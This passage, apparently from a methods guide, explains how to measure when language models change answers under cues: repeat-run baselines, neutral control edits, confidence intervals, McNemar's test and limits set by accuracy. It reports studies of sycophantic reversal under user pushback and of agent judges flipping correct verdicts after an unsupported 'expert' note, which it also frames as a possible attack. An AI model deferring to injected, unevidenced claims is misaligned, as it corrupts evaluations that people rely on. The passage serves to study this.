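A tester can measure random variation by running the identical prompt twice and counting the answers that differ, which gives the repeat-run baseline. The tester can measure the effect of changing the prompt at all by replacing the cue with a neutral edit that has about the same length and position but favours no answer. Suppose "A professor thinks the answer is C" changes 20 per cent of a model's answers, "A professor read this question on Tuesday" changes 12 per cent, and a plain second run changes 5 per cent. Much of the 20 per cent may then be unrelated to the cue's support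 for C.

### Changes between runs of the same prompt

Two runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 often differ, even though the model always picks the most likely next token. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

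The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so a model's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the lab used software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test, this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

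Rounding differences are tiny and matter mainly when no token has a probability near 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across different hardware and batch sizes and found that those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. Small differences can also grow over a long reply. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the problem is worst in reasoning models, where one different token early in the reply can lead to a different chain of thought.

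How much answers vary between runs depends heavily on the task. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times at temperature 0 on eight sets of questions. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6 per cent of a set of logic puzzles, but on only 50 per cent of college mathematics questions. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, did so on 7 per cent of the mathematics questions.

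Requiring ten runs to agree is much stricter than using a repeat-run baseline, which compares only two. If a model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, two runs differ 18 per cent of the time, but ten runs include at least one disagreement about 65 per cent of the time.

The baseline is sometimes as large as the effect under study. Ok and colleagues report that reordering the options changed closed models' answers about as often as repeating the question with the options in the same order did. Without the same-order repeat, a reader would have attributed all those changes to option order.

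### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

*The Coin Flip Judge?*, by Abel Yagubyan, measures how much a judge's verdicts vary when it compares the same two replies many times. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and the 29 tasks ranged from coding to ethics. Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good replies, which makes this a hard test, and asked each judge for 50 verdicts on each pair at temperature 1. His flip rate for a pair is:

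flip rate = 1 − share of verdicts that match the most common verdict

The mean flip rate was 13.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the instability came from a minority of pairs. The medians were only 4 and 6 per cent, but each judge had a flip rate above 20 per cent on eight of the 29 pairs. In a smaller test with ten verdicts per pair at temperature 0, the means fell to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent.

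The average flip rate of about 14 per cent understates how often a verdict would change in a new run, which Yagubyan puts at one in seven. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the majority, whereas a repeat-run baseline measures how often two single verdicts differ. If a judge prefers reply A in 86 per cent of its verdicts and reply B in the rest, the flip rate is 14 per cent, but two verdicts differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24 per cent of the time. In general, the chance that two runs differ is between the flip rate and twice the flip rate.

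The figures may also be too high because Yagubyan randomised the order of the two replies from one trial to the next, so some of the changes may be order effects. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50 per cent on one pair. A judge that always chose the reply in the same position could produce that figure without any randomness of its own. A baseline with a fixed order would rule out such effects.

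More verdicts make the outcome steadier. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87 per cent of the time, and the majority of 11 verdicts matched it about 95 per cent of the time. For the 15 least stable pairs, it took 15 verdicts to reach 90 per cent.

### Why subtracting the baseline doesn't give the size of the effect

If 42 per cent of answers change when a cue is added and 33 per cent change without it, the cue's true effect may be much larger than the 9-point difference.

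Take a question with two options. Without the cue, the model answers X with probability p, and with the cue it answers X with probability q. If the runs are independent, the answers differ when one run gives X and the other doesn't:

expected change rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs without the cue differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs with it differ with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two repeat-run rates is:

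average repeat-run rate = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves:

excess = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

The expected change rate exceeds the average repeat-run rate by the square of the shift in the probability of X. Suppose the cue lowers that probability by 0.3, from p = 0.9 to q = 0.6. The expected change rate is then 0.42. The repeat-run rates are 0.18 without the cue and 0.48 with it, which average 0.33, so the excess is 0.09. A shift of 0.1 would leave an excess of only 0.01, which a test could easily miss.

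Subtracting only the baseline measured without the cue doesn't solve the problem. If p = 0.5, the expected change rate and the baseline are both 0.5 for any q, so their difference is zero even if the cue makes the model answer X every time. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the difference is negative because the cue makes the model's answers less random.

The square root of the excess gives the shift in probability for a single question, but not the average shift for a whole test, because the excess is then the average of the squared shifts. An excess of 9 per cent could mean that a cue moved the probability by 30 percentage points on every question, or that it completely reversed the answer on 9 questions in 100 and had no effect on the others. In the second case, the average shift is only 9 points.

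The excess over the average of both baselines is a cautious estimate because it can't be larger than the average size of the shift. The two are equal when the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, since both baselines are then zero. The more random the answers, the further the excess can fall below the average shift. Lukassen and colleagues estimated the effect of swapping replies at 6 points or less in five recent judges, but they had subtracted repeat-run changes, so the swap may have moved those judges' probabilities by more than that.

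Estimating p and q directly is a better way to find the size. The cue-directed shift does this by comparing how often the model answers X in each condition, so random changes in the two directions cancel out on average.

The subtraction also works if both conditions are compared with the same fixed answer, as in Huang and Zhang's sycophancy test, where every conversation contains an earlier answer. If that answer is X, the model abandons it with probability 1 − p in the control and 1 − q after the user's pushback, so the difference is p − q. In the example above, that is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is the full shift.

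Two fresh runs would be a poor substitute for this control, because models tend to stick to an answer they can see. On the moral stories, every model changed its earlier verdict much less often than it would have if it had judged the story afresh. But the control rate wasn't always small. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its earlier answer up to 26 per cent of the time without any pushback.

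### What makes a good neutral edit

A neutral edit should change about as much text as the cue does. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that models changed their answers more often when a paraphrase altered more of the tokens. A cue that alters 3 per cent of the text would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase that alters 20 per cent, and the opposite mismatch would exaggerate the cue's effect. After matching the amount of change, the study could not distinguish the effect of changing a patient's gender in a medical prompt from that of a paraphrase. Without this control, the number of changed answers would have suggested that the models relied on gender, which the data don't support.

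The position of a control edit also matters. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested whether details such as names affect a model's decisions. Its 20 control versions of each case replaced words in the same part of the text with random words of equal token length. Random words can spoil the meaning, so these edits may be less neutral than a paraphrase.

The study's comparison of the two kinds of edit is a bigger problem. It counts a "win" for each case in which the targeted edit changed the decision and the average change rate of the 20 controls was lower. That average is always lower unless all 20 controls changed the decision too, so the win rate is almost the same as the targeted edit's ordinary change rate. A model that changed its decision at random after 60 per cent of all edits would have a win rate of about 60 per cent, above the 55 per cent that the study treats as evidence of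 a targeted effect. Subtracting the average control rate from the targeted rate would at least give this model a score of about zero.

An edit meant to be neutral can still affect a model's answers. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) checked its edits by asking 26 models each question 30 times with the original prompt and 30 times with the edited one. The differences in the number of right answers centred on zero, so the edits didn't systematically raise or lower accuracy. However, an edit can leave accuracy unchanged and still alter many individual answers.

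*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models turned 150 requests into correctly formatted calls to software tools. The researchers ran the original prompts ten times at temperature 0 and also tried four harmless variations, such as removing spare spaces or putting neutral labels around the request. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 80 and 82 per cent with every variation, but failed on different requests each time.

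Chen and colleagues report that the spread between variations was 11 to 58 times as large as the spread between repeat runs. They seem to have compared total scores for the repeat runs with results on single requests for the variations, and totals naturally vary much less than single results. The published figures can be converted to a common scale, the share of requests that pass in one version and fail in the other.

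| Model | Two runs of the same prompt | Two harmless variations (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.1% | about 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 1% | about 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 1% | about 3.5% |

Harmless edits still mattered more than repeat runs for two of the models, but not for Llama 3.3 70B.

Text that should be irrelevant greatly affects some judges' verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave judges two replies from the same model and added placebo labels with no bearing on quality. With a basic prompt, the labels shifted the verdicts of four of the five judges toward one side by 18 to 49 percentage points. A tester who showed these judges a meaningful label without also trying a placebo could easily mistake the effect of having any label for the effect of that label's meaning.

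Neutral text can also show which part of an edit causes its effect. In one experiment, Huang and Zhang added a written rationale to the model's earlier verdict, which made some models slightly more resistant to pushback. Filler of the same length, with assurances of careful thought but no argument, gave much of the same protection, so most of the benefit came from the length and form of the text.

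### Typing errors that push verdicts in one direction

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied edits that many people would expect to be neutral. They asked four judges whether each of 3,822 replies supported person A, person B or neither. The replies answered questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two employees on a double shift "lacked the stamina". The researchers then added typing errors, used informal spellings or removed punctuation, and asked the judges again.

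The study's "self-baseline flip rate" is the share of replies on which a judge's verdict changes between the clean text and the altered text. Comparing each judge with itself matters because the judges have different tendencies. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, chose person B about twice as often as person A on the clean replies.

Ryu and colleagues divide the changed answers into three kinds: from neither person to one of them, from one person to neither, and from one person to the other. The table covers typing errors at a level the researchers consider realistic, where each word of three or more letters has a 30 per cent chance of an error.

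| Judge | Verdicts that changed | From neither to a person | From a person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

A two-sided binomial test compares the last two columns. It calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if changes in both directions were equally likely. The probability was below 0.001 for each of the three open judges. GPT-5.4's split of 30 to 24 could easily be due to chance.

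Changes between repeat runs can't explain a split of 240 to 2, although they can contribute to the overall rate. When a judge gets the same prompt twice, a change from "neither" to a person is exactly as likely as the reverse, because nothing distinguishes the first run from the second. These changes therefore add equally to both columns on average.

Changes that would have happened without the cue can inflate the overall rate. Ryu and colleagues argue that the self-baseline factors out a judge's instability, but one verdict on the clean text can't show how often a second verdict on the same text would differ. The concern is small for the three open judges, which ran without random sampling. GPT-5.4 ran through a commercial service, and the study gives no repeat-run rate for it, so the typing errors may have caused few of the changes in its 1.7 per cent rate.

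The researchers call a change in the answer from "neither" to a person "fabricated" bias. They did not check whether the judge picked the person the stereotype targets, or have people confirm that the altered replies kept their meaning. Still, the result shows that a supposedly neutral edit can shift answers in a particular direction. A tester using such an edit as a control should check which way the answers move as well as how many change.

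### How precise is a rate from 80 items?

Even with a perfect control, a change rate from a small test is only a rough estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The Wilson interval suits shares such as change rates:

interval = [r + z²/2N ± z√(r(1 − r)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

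Here r is the observed rate, N is the number of items and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

GPT-4 changed 37 of 80 verdicts in one match-up of the 2023 judge experiment and 4 of 80 in the other. The Wilson interval for 37 changes runs from about 36 to 57 per cent, and for 4 changes from about 2 to 12 per cent. The first rate is clearly high, although it is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The second could reflect a real order effect of one verdict in ten, or a repeat-run baseline of 3 per cent with no order effect.

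The simpler textbook interval, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/N), relies on an approximation that is poor for small tests. If none of 80 answers changed, it would run from 0 to 0 per cent, showing no uncertainty at all, while the Wilson interval would run from 0 to about 4.6 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from random variation in a model's answers to a given question, from data noise, which comes from using a limited sample of questions. Running the same questions more times reduces only prediction noise. A hundred runs of the same 80 questions could give a very precise change rate for those questions and still leave the rate for other questions of the same kind uncertain.

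### Items that share a source

The Wilson interval assumes that the items are independent, but many tests contain groups of similar items. Ryu and colleagues made their 3,822 items from only 42 questions, each with 91 pairs of names. If typing errors confuse a judge on one version of a question, they may well confuse it on the other 90. Treating all 3,822 items as independent would make the interval too narrow.

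A standard formula estimates how much information such a test loses:

effective number of items = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. With 91 items per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 10, so 3,822 items carry about as much information as 382 independent ones. If every version of a question always gave the same result, they would carry as much information as 42 independent items.

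*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval when results within a group tend to rise and fall together. Another method is the cluster bootstrap, available in the software library *evalci* (2026). For the typing-error data, it would draw 42 questions at random from the original 42, allowing repeats, and keep all 91 versions of each question drawn. It would then calculate the change rate, repeat the process thousands of times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. Drawing individual items instead would break up the groups, so the interval would not account for the correlation within them.

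Repeated answers to one question also form a group. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate is 13.3 per cent across 1,450 verdicts. Treating the verdicts as independent would give an interval of roughly 12 to 15 per cent. The paper's bootstrap interval is wider, at 7.7 to 19.4 per cent, because its width reflects the 29 tasks rather than the number of verdicts.

Ryu and colleagues checked whether a few questions were responsible for their result by counting the changes in each direction for each of the 42 questions. They did this for text with typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation combined. Llama-3.1-8B moved from "neither" to a person more often than the reverse on 41 questions and tied on the other. Qwen3-8B did so on 39 questions, with one in the opposite direction and two ties. Gemma's split was 14 to 6, with 22 ties, which is not statistically significant.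 They did not repeat this check for typing errors alone, so Gemma's split of 31 to 9 in that condition is less secure than its item-level test suggests.

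## How is the share of changed answers related to accuracy?

With an answer key, a tester can sort changed answers into three kinds: right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to another wrong answer. The change rate counts all three, but the change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the first two.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, then answers them again with an added remark that names a wrong option.

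| Without the remark | With the remark | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 66 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 6 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 10 |

The model's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent. Both measures follow from the table:

change rate = (right to wrong + wrong to right + wrong to another wrong) / N = (14 + 4 + 6) / 100 = 24%

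accuracy difference = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / N = (4 − 14) / 100 = −10 points

The remark named a wrong option, so the model can't have reached its four new right answers by following it. These may be due to random variation, or the remark may have led the model to look at the question more closely. The table doesn't show how many of the 14 lost answers went to the option in the remark, and finding that out requires the cue-directed shift.

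The harmful change rate measures the damage among answers that were right to begin with:

harmful change rate = right to wrong / right without the cue = 14 / 80 = 17.5%

The helpful change rate is the matching share of initially wrong answers that become right, here 4 of 20, or 20 per cent. It is higher than the harmful rate although accuracy fell, because the model had 80 right answers to lose and only 20 wrong ones to correct:

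accuracy difference = (1 − initial accuracy) × helpful change rate − initial accuracy × harmful change rate

With the figures above, this is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.175 = −0.1.

The harmful and helpful change rates can both be well above zero without any cue. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40. On average it guesses 10 of them right, so its accuracy is 70 per cent. If it guesses afresh in a second run, it will lose about 7.5 of those 10 correct answers and gain about 7.5 new ones. The harmful change rate is then 7.5 / 70, or about 11 per cent, and the helpful change rate is 7.5 / 30, or 25 per cent. Both rates therefore need a repeat-run baseline, as the change rate does.

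### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) checks whether a difference in accuracy on the same questions could easily be due to chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for checking whether a cheaper or faster version of a language model has become less accurate.

The test uses only the 18 answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the remark has no effect on accuracy, each change is as likely to be a loss as a gain, and a split of 14 to 4 or a more uneven one would occur about 3.1 per cent of the time. Ryu and colleagues used the same binomial calculation for verdicts that changed after typing errors, but they compared the two directions of change rather than losses and gains.

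Before computers, an approximation was easier to calculate:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and c is the number that went from wrong to right. For the example, the statistic is 10² / 18, or about 5.6. If the cue had no effect on accuracy, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time, so 5.6 is significant at the usual threshold. The approximation gives probabilities that are too low when counts are small, so *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. For the example, this correction gives a statistic of 4.5 and a probability of 3.4 per cent, which is closer to the exact 3.1 per cent than the uncorrected 1.8 per cent.

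A cruder method would treat 80 right answers out of 100 and 70 out of 100 as results from two unrelated sets of questions. It would put the probability of chance alone producing a difference this large at about 10 per cent, and so miss the effect. It allows for the possibility that one set of questions was harder, which can't happen when both runs use the same questions. Kübler and colleagues give the example of two versions of a model that are each right about half the time and differ in correctness on a tenth of the questions. Treating their results as independent makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. With the paired test, Kübler and colleagues could attribute a loss of only 0.79 points in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B to a real decline, because chance alone would produce a loss as clear only about 0.002 per cent of the time.

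A short test can also be informative if most of the changes go in the same direction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method corrects eight errors and introduces one. Nine coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 4 per cent of the time.

### Many changes behind the same accuracy

McNemar's test can't rule out reliance on a cue. If 12 answers changed from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right when a cue was added, accuracy would stay the same and the test would detect no difference, even if the cue had caused all 24 changes.

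This problem often arises in model compression, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Developers usually check a compressed model by comparing its accuracy with the original's, but Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that accuracy can stay similar while many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

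In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median share of questions whose correctness changed was about five times the median difference in accuracy. In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Singh also compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Only the first version was right on 9.12 per cent of the problems, and only the second was right on 8.54 per cent, so their accuracies differed by just 0.58 percentage points.

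These comparisons involved no cue, but the arithmetic is the same. They also add to the confusion over names. Dutta and colleagues count only changes in correctness as "flips", which leaves out moves from one wrong answer to another. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models that choose between options, counts every change of option as a flip. In the 100-question example, the flip rate would be 18 per cent by the first definition and 24 per cent by the second.

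Kübler and colleagues object that answers also flip when nobody has altered the model, so a count of flips alone is weak evidence of damage. The same objection applies to tests of cues, where the repeat-run baseline is used to address it.

Singh stresses that a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two accuracies are equal, since a small test may be unable to detect the difference. To show that a cue changes accuracy by less than some margin, a tester needs enough questions:

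questions needed ≈ 6.18 × d / m²

Here d is the share of questions whose correctness changes and m is the margin. The formula gives an 80 per cent chance of success if the true difference is zero and the tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly declaring the accuracies equivalent. With d at 18 per cent, as in the example, and a margin of 2 points, the test needs about 2,800 questions. This number depends on how many answers change correctness, not on how hard the questions are.

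### The limits that accuracy sets

When an edit preserves the right answer, accuracy limits how high or low the change rate can be.

The lower limit is the accuracy difference, just as a conflict rate can't be smaller than the difference in win rates.

The upper limit exists because two different answers to a question with one right answer can't both be right. Every changed answer therefore means at least one error in the two runs. If A is the mean accuracy of the runs, they contain 2N(1 − A) errors between them, and no more than that many answers can have changed:

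|A₁ − A₂| ≤ change rate ≤ 2(1 − A)

In the 100-question example, the mean accuracy is 75 per cent, so the change rate has to be between 10 and 50 per cent. Counting the errors more carefully gives the exact rate. A change between right and wrong uses up one error, while a question with two wrong answers uses up two:

change rate = 2(1 − A) − share that moved to another wrong answer − 2 × share that kept the same wrong answer

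This is 50 − 6 − 20 = 24 per cent.

A very accurate model can't have a high change rate, whatever its preferences. At a mean accuracy of 98 per cent, the change rate can be at most 4 per cent, and at 90 per cent it can be at most 20 per cent. When mean accuracy is 50 per cent or lower, it doesn't limit the change rate.

An inaccurate model can also have a low change rate if it repeats its errors. For example, a judge might have a mean accuracy of 76 per cent and a conflict rate of 5 per cent, which are typical figures for the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. With only two possible verdicts, it can't change from one wrong verdict to another, so by the formula it chose the wrong reply in both orders on 21.5 per cent of pairs.

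The upper limit explains part of Wei and colleagues' finding that models change more answers in harder subjects. With 90.4 per cent accuracy in government and politics, PaLM 2 could change at most 19.2 per cent of its answers, and it changed 7.8 per cent. In mathematics, where its accuracy was too low to limit the changes, it changed 63.3 per cent. These rates are 41 and 63 per cent of their respective maximums. By this measure, PaLM 2 was still less stable in mathematics, but by a factor of about one and a half instead of about eight.

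When an edit changes the right answer, the upper limit applies to the share of unchanged answers instead. A model that gives the same answer to both versions must be wrong at least once, so this share can't exceed 2(1 − A). The sum of the two shortcut selection ratios has the same limit. These limits don't apply to questions without an answer key, such as moral dilemmas.

### Does the link go beyond arithmetic?

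Ok and colleagues extended the limit to tests with more than two versions. In their rotation test, a question with K options appears K times and counts as a flip if the model's choice changes at any point. Such a test gives KN answers and KN(1 − A) errors, and every flip requires at least one error:

flip rate ≤ min(1, K(1 − A))

With four options and an accuracy of 90 per cent, the flip rate can be as high as 40 per cent. With ten options and the same accuracy, it can reach 100 per cent, because the model has more chances to make a mistake across ten versions of a question.

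Across their 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. A value of −1 would mean that ranking the results by accuracy gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by flip rate. To find out how much of this the limit could explain, Ok and colleagues calculated a scaled flip rate:

scaled flip rate = flip rate / min(1, K(1 − A))

They shuffled these scaled rates among results with the same number of options, then converted them back using each result's limit. This breaks any link between accuracy and the scaled rate, so the remaining correlation comes from the limit alone.

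| Questions | Observed correlation | Typical correlation from the limit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | −0.74 | −0.76 |
| Four options, accuracy above 75% | −0.94 | −0.95 |
| Four options, accuracy up to 75% | −0.88 | 0.00 |
| Ten options | −0.98 | 0.00 |

On two-option questions, and on four-option questions that the models mostly answered correctly, the arithmetic limit can explain the whole correlation. On the other questions the limit has no effect, but more accurate models still changed fewer answers. The ten-option results cover only 20 models, so chance could produce correlations as strong as about −0.45, but the correlation of −0.98 is far outside that range.

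Ok and colleagues also measured accuracy on one fifth of the questions and the flip rate on the other four fifths, and found a correlation of −0.94. The correlation between the flip rate on one benchmark and accuracy on five others was −0.89. The link therefore doesn't exist only because both figures come from the same answers. But the limit still affects these results, because a model that is accurate on one part of a benchmark is usually accurate on the rest, so the results where the limit has no effect are better evidence of a real link.

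### Reliance on a cue or weakness at the task?

A high change rate could mean that a model strongly prefers certain positions, or that it knows so little that even a weak preference can decide its answer. The strong correlation with accuracy points to lack of knowledge, as does another result from the same experiment. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of a model's two leading options when the question was in its original order. When a question whose answer changed is paired at random with one whose answer stayed the same, the changed one has the smaller gap about 85 per cent of the time.

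This pattern holds even among questions that a model got wrong in every order, where some answers moved between wrong options and others stayed the same. Accuracy is zero for both groups, but the moving answer still had the smaller gap about 76 per cent of the time, so the pattern doesn't arise just because models are unsure of the questions they get wrong. Ok and colleagues point out that the experiment doesn't establish that uncertainty causes the changes.

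They also tried removing the models' letter preferences with PriDe, a method from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues' study of multiple-choice questions. PriDe estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of the text beside it, then divides the model's probabilities by that estimate. The share of questions with changing answers barely moved, as about 3.5 per cent of questions became stable but 2.7 per cent became unstable. If an overall preference for certain letters were the main reason for the changes, removing it should have prevented many more of them. However, PriDe applies one average estimate to every question, so it can't remove preferences that vary from question to question.

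Option order still affected the models' answers. The models always gave their most likely answer, and only the order differed between versions, so the order caused every change of answer. A model relies on a cue most when it has little other evidence, so weakness at a task contributes to reliance as well as being a rival explanation for changed answers. The change rate shows how often a cue decides the answer on a particular test, but it is a poor measure of how strong the model's underlying preference is. Two models with the same preference for the first option will have different change rates if one knows the subject better.

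To separate the two, Ok and colleagues add a second measure, positional skew, which is how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the letters, counting only the questions whose answers change. The skew is high if a model picks A in every rotation and zero if its changing answers are spread evenly over A to D. Its correlation with accuracy was only −0.33. Unlike the flip rate, the skew fell clearly when PriDe removed the models' letter preferences, and the answers that changed tended to land on the letters the models had preferred. A low skew doesn't prove that position has no influence, because a model may favour A on some questions and D on others.

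### Steadier answers are not always better

The reversal product, a method from Wei and colleagues, had the opposite effect to PriDe. It presents each question with the options in one order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities of each option's text, and chooses the text with the largest product. Ok and colleagues compared both methods on questions with at least four options. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference between a model's accuracy when every right answer has the letter that suits the model best and its accuracy when every right answer has the letter that suits it worst.

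| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with changing answers | – | Almost no change | About a third fewer |
| Accuracy gap between letters | 16.7 points | 9.6 points | 8.2 points |
| Change in accuracy | – | +0.5 points | +2.8 points |
| Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order | – | +0.3 points | +6.2 points |

PriDe and the reversal product look similar by the accuracy gap, but by the flip rate PriDe seems to do nothing, while the reversal product looks like a large improvement. However, for about two in five of the questions that the reversal product made stable, the stable answer was wrong. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that answer most often across the different orders.

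If a program runs a question through a model in a fixed set of orders and always returns the most common answer, its share of changed answers is zero by design, even if the model is guessing. A drop in this share after a correction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many answers became consistently right and how many became consistently wrong.

### When an agent acts as the judge

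Developers increasingly use an agent, a language model that can run programs and inspect files, to judge whether another agent has completed a task. Such a judge might be harder to sway because it can check the work itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models on about 980 completed tasks from five datasets. The tasks included reorganising files, updating databases and fixing software, and automatic checks had established which attempts succeeded.

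Each judge assessed every attempt three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then added a note claiming, without evidence, that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, and the judge assessed the attempt three more times. Because the only possible verdicts were "pass" and "fail", any change was to the verdict in the note. A change was harmful if the judge's original verdict had been right and helpful if it had been wrong.

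The change rates in this table follow from the published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy with the note | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 | 150 | 62.3% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 | 81 | 75.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 | 126 | 67.8% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 | 120 | 62.8% | 32% |

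Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. It made 287 harmful changes and 150 helpful ones, a net loss of 137 correct verdicts, which lowered its accuracy by 14 points. Its helpful change rate (65 per cent) was higher than its harmful change rate (38 per cent), but its accuracy still fell because it started with more than three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. McNemar's statistic is about 43, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance.

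Sonnet 4.6 changed 159 verdicts, all towards the note, but its accuracy hardly moved and its McNemar's statistic is only about 0.06. Comparing only its accuracy with and without the note would not have revealed these changes. The contrast is sharper for Qwen3-235B on 83 database tasks. It changed 36 of its 47 right verdicts to wrong ones and 34 of its 36 wrong verdicts to right ones. It therefore changed 84 per cent of its verdicts, but its accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

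Some of these changes may be random. Taking the majority of three assessments makes a verdict steadier, but if a judge passes an attempt 70 per cent of the time, two such majorities would still differ about a third of the time. Because the note always opposed the earlier verdict, every random change would look like deference to the expert. A repeat-run baseline would show how common such changes are.

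The 14-point loss also depends on the note always contradicting the judge, whereas in ordinary use a reviewer's note would sometimes agree with it. If notes were randomly "pass" or "fail", about half would contradict the judge, and Opus 4.7 would lose about 7 points, assuming the agreeing notes changed nothing. If it received only false notes, as in a deliberate attack, no helpful changes would offset the harmful ones, and its accuracy would fall to 47 per cent.

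A helpful change doesn't always mean the judge reasoned better. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, compare the judges' work with and without the note. The panel attributed only about a third of the helpful changes to better investigation. In one of these, an agent had claimed a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from seeing the list. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With the note, it found an archived copy of the list and saw the film wasn't there. In most other cases, the judge either reinterpreted evidence it already had or adopted the expert's supposed verdict, which happened to be right.

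In a separate test with Sonnet 4.6, adding an instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts lowered the harmful change rate from 18 to 5 per cent and the helpful change rate from 30 to 12 per cent. Brown and colleagues emphasise that the helpful rate fell by more points (18 against 13). But the harmful rate is a share of right verdicts and the helpful rate is a share of wrong ones, and Sonnet 4.6 had about three right verdicts for every wrong one. At that ratio, the instruction would prevent roughly two harmful changes for every helpful one it prevented.

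## Does accuracy on a debiased test set show the same reliance?

A debiased test set is one where the shortcut doesn't lead to the right answer. A tester can compare a model's accuracy on such a set with its ordinary accuracy instead of counting changed answers. Researchers build these sets by writing new items, editing existing ones, or selecting existing items to which the shortcut doesn't apply. Accuracy can be low on any of these sets for reasons other than the shortcut, and the likely reasons depend on how the set was built.

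### New items

McCoy and colleagues wrote new items for their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Besides word overlap, it covers two narrower rules. Under the subsequence rule, a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent rule, a sentence entails every complete phrase or clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

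For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails. They generated 1,000 items from each template, or 10,000 per rule. To keep the items fair, they used only nouns that were plausible subjects or objects for the verbs, and only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the relevant constructions.

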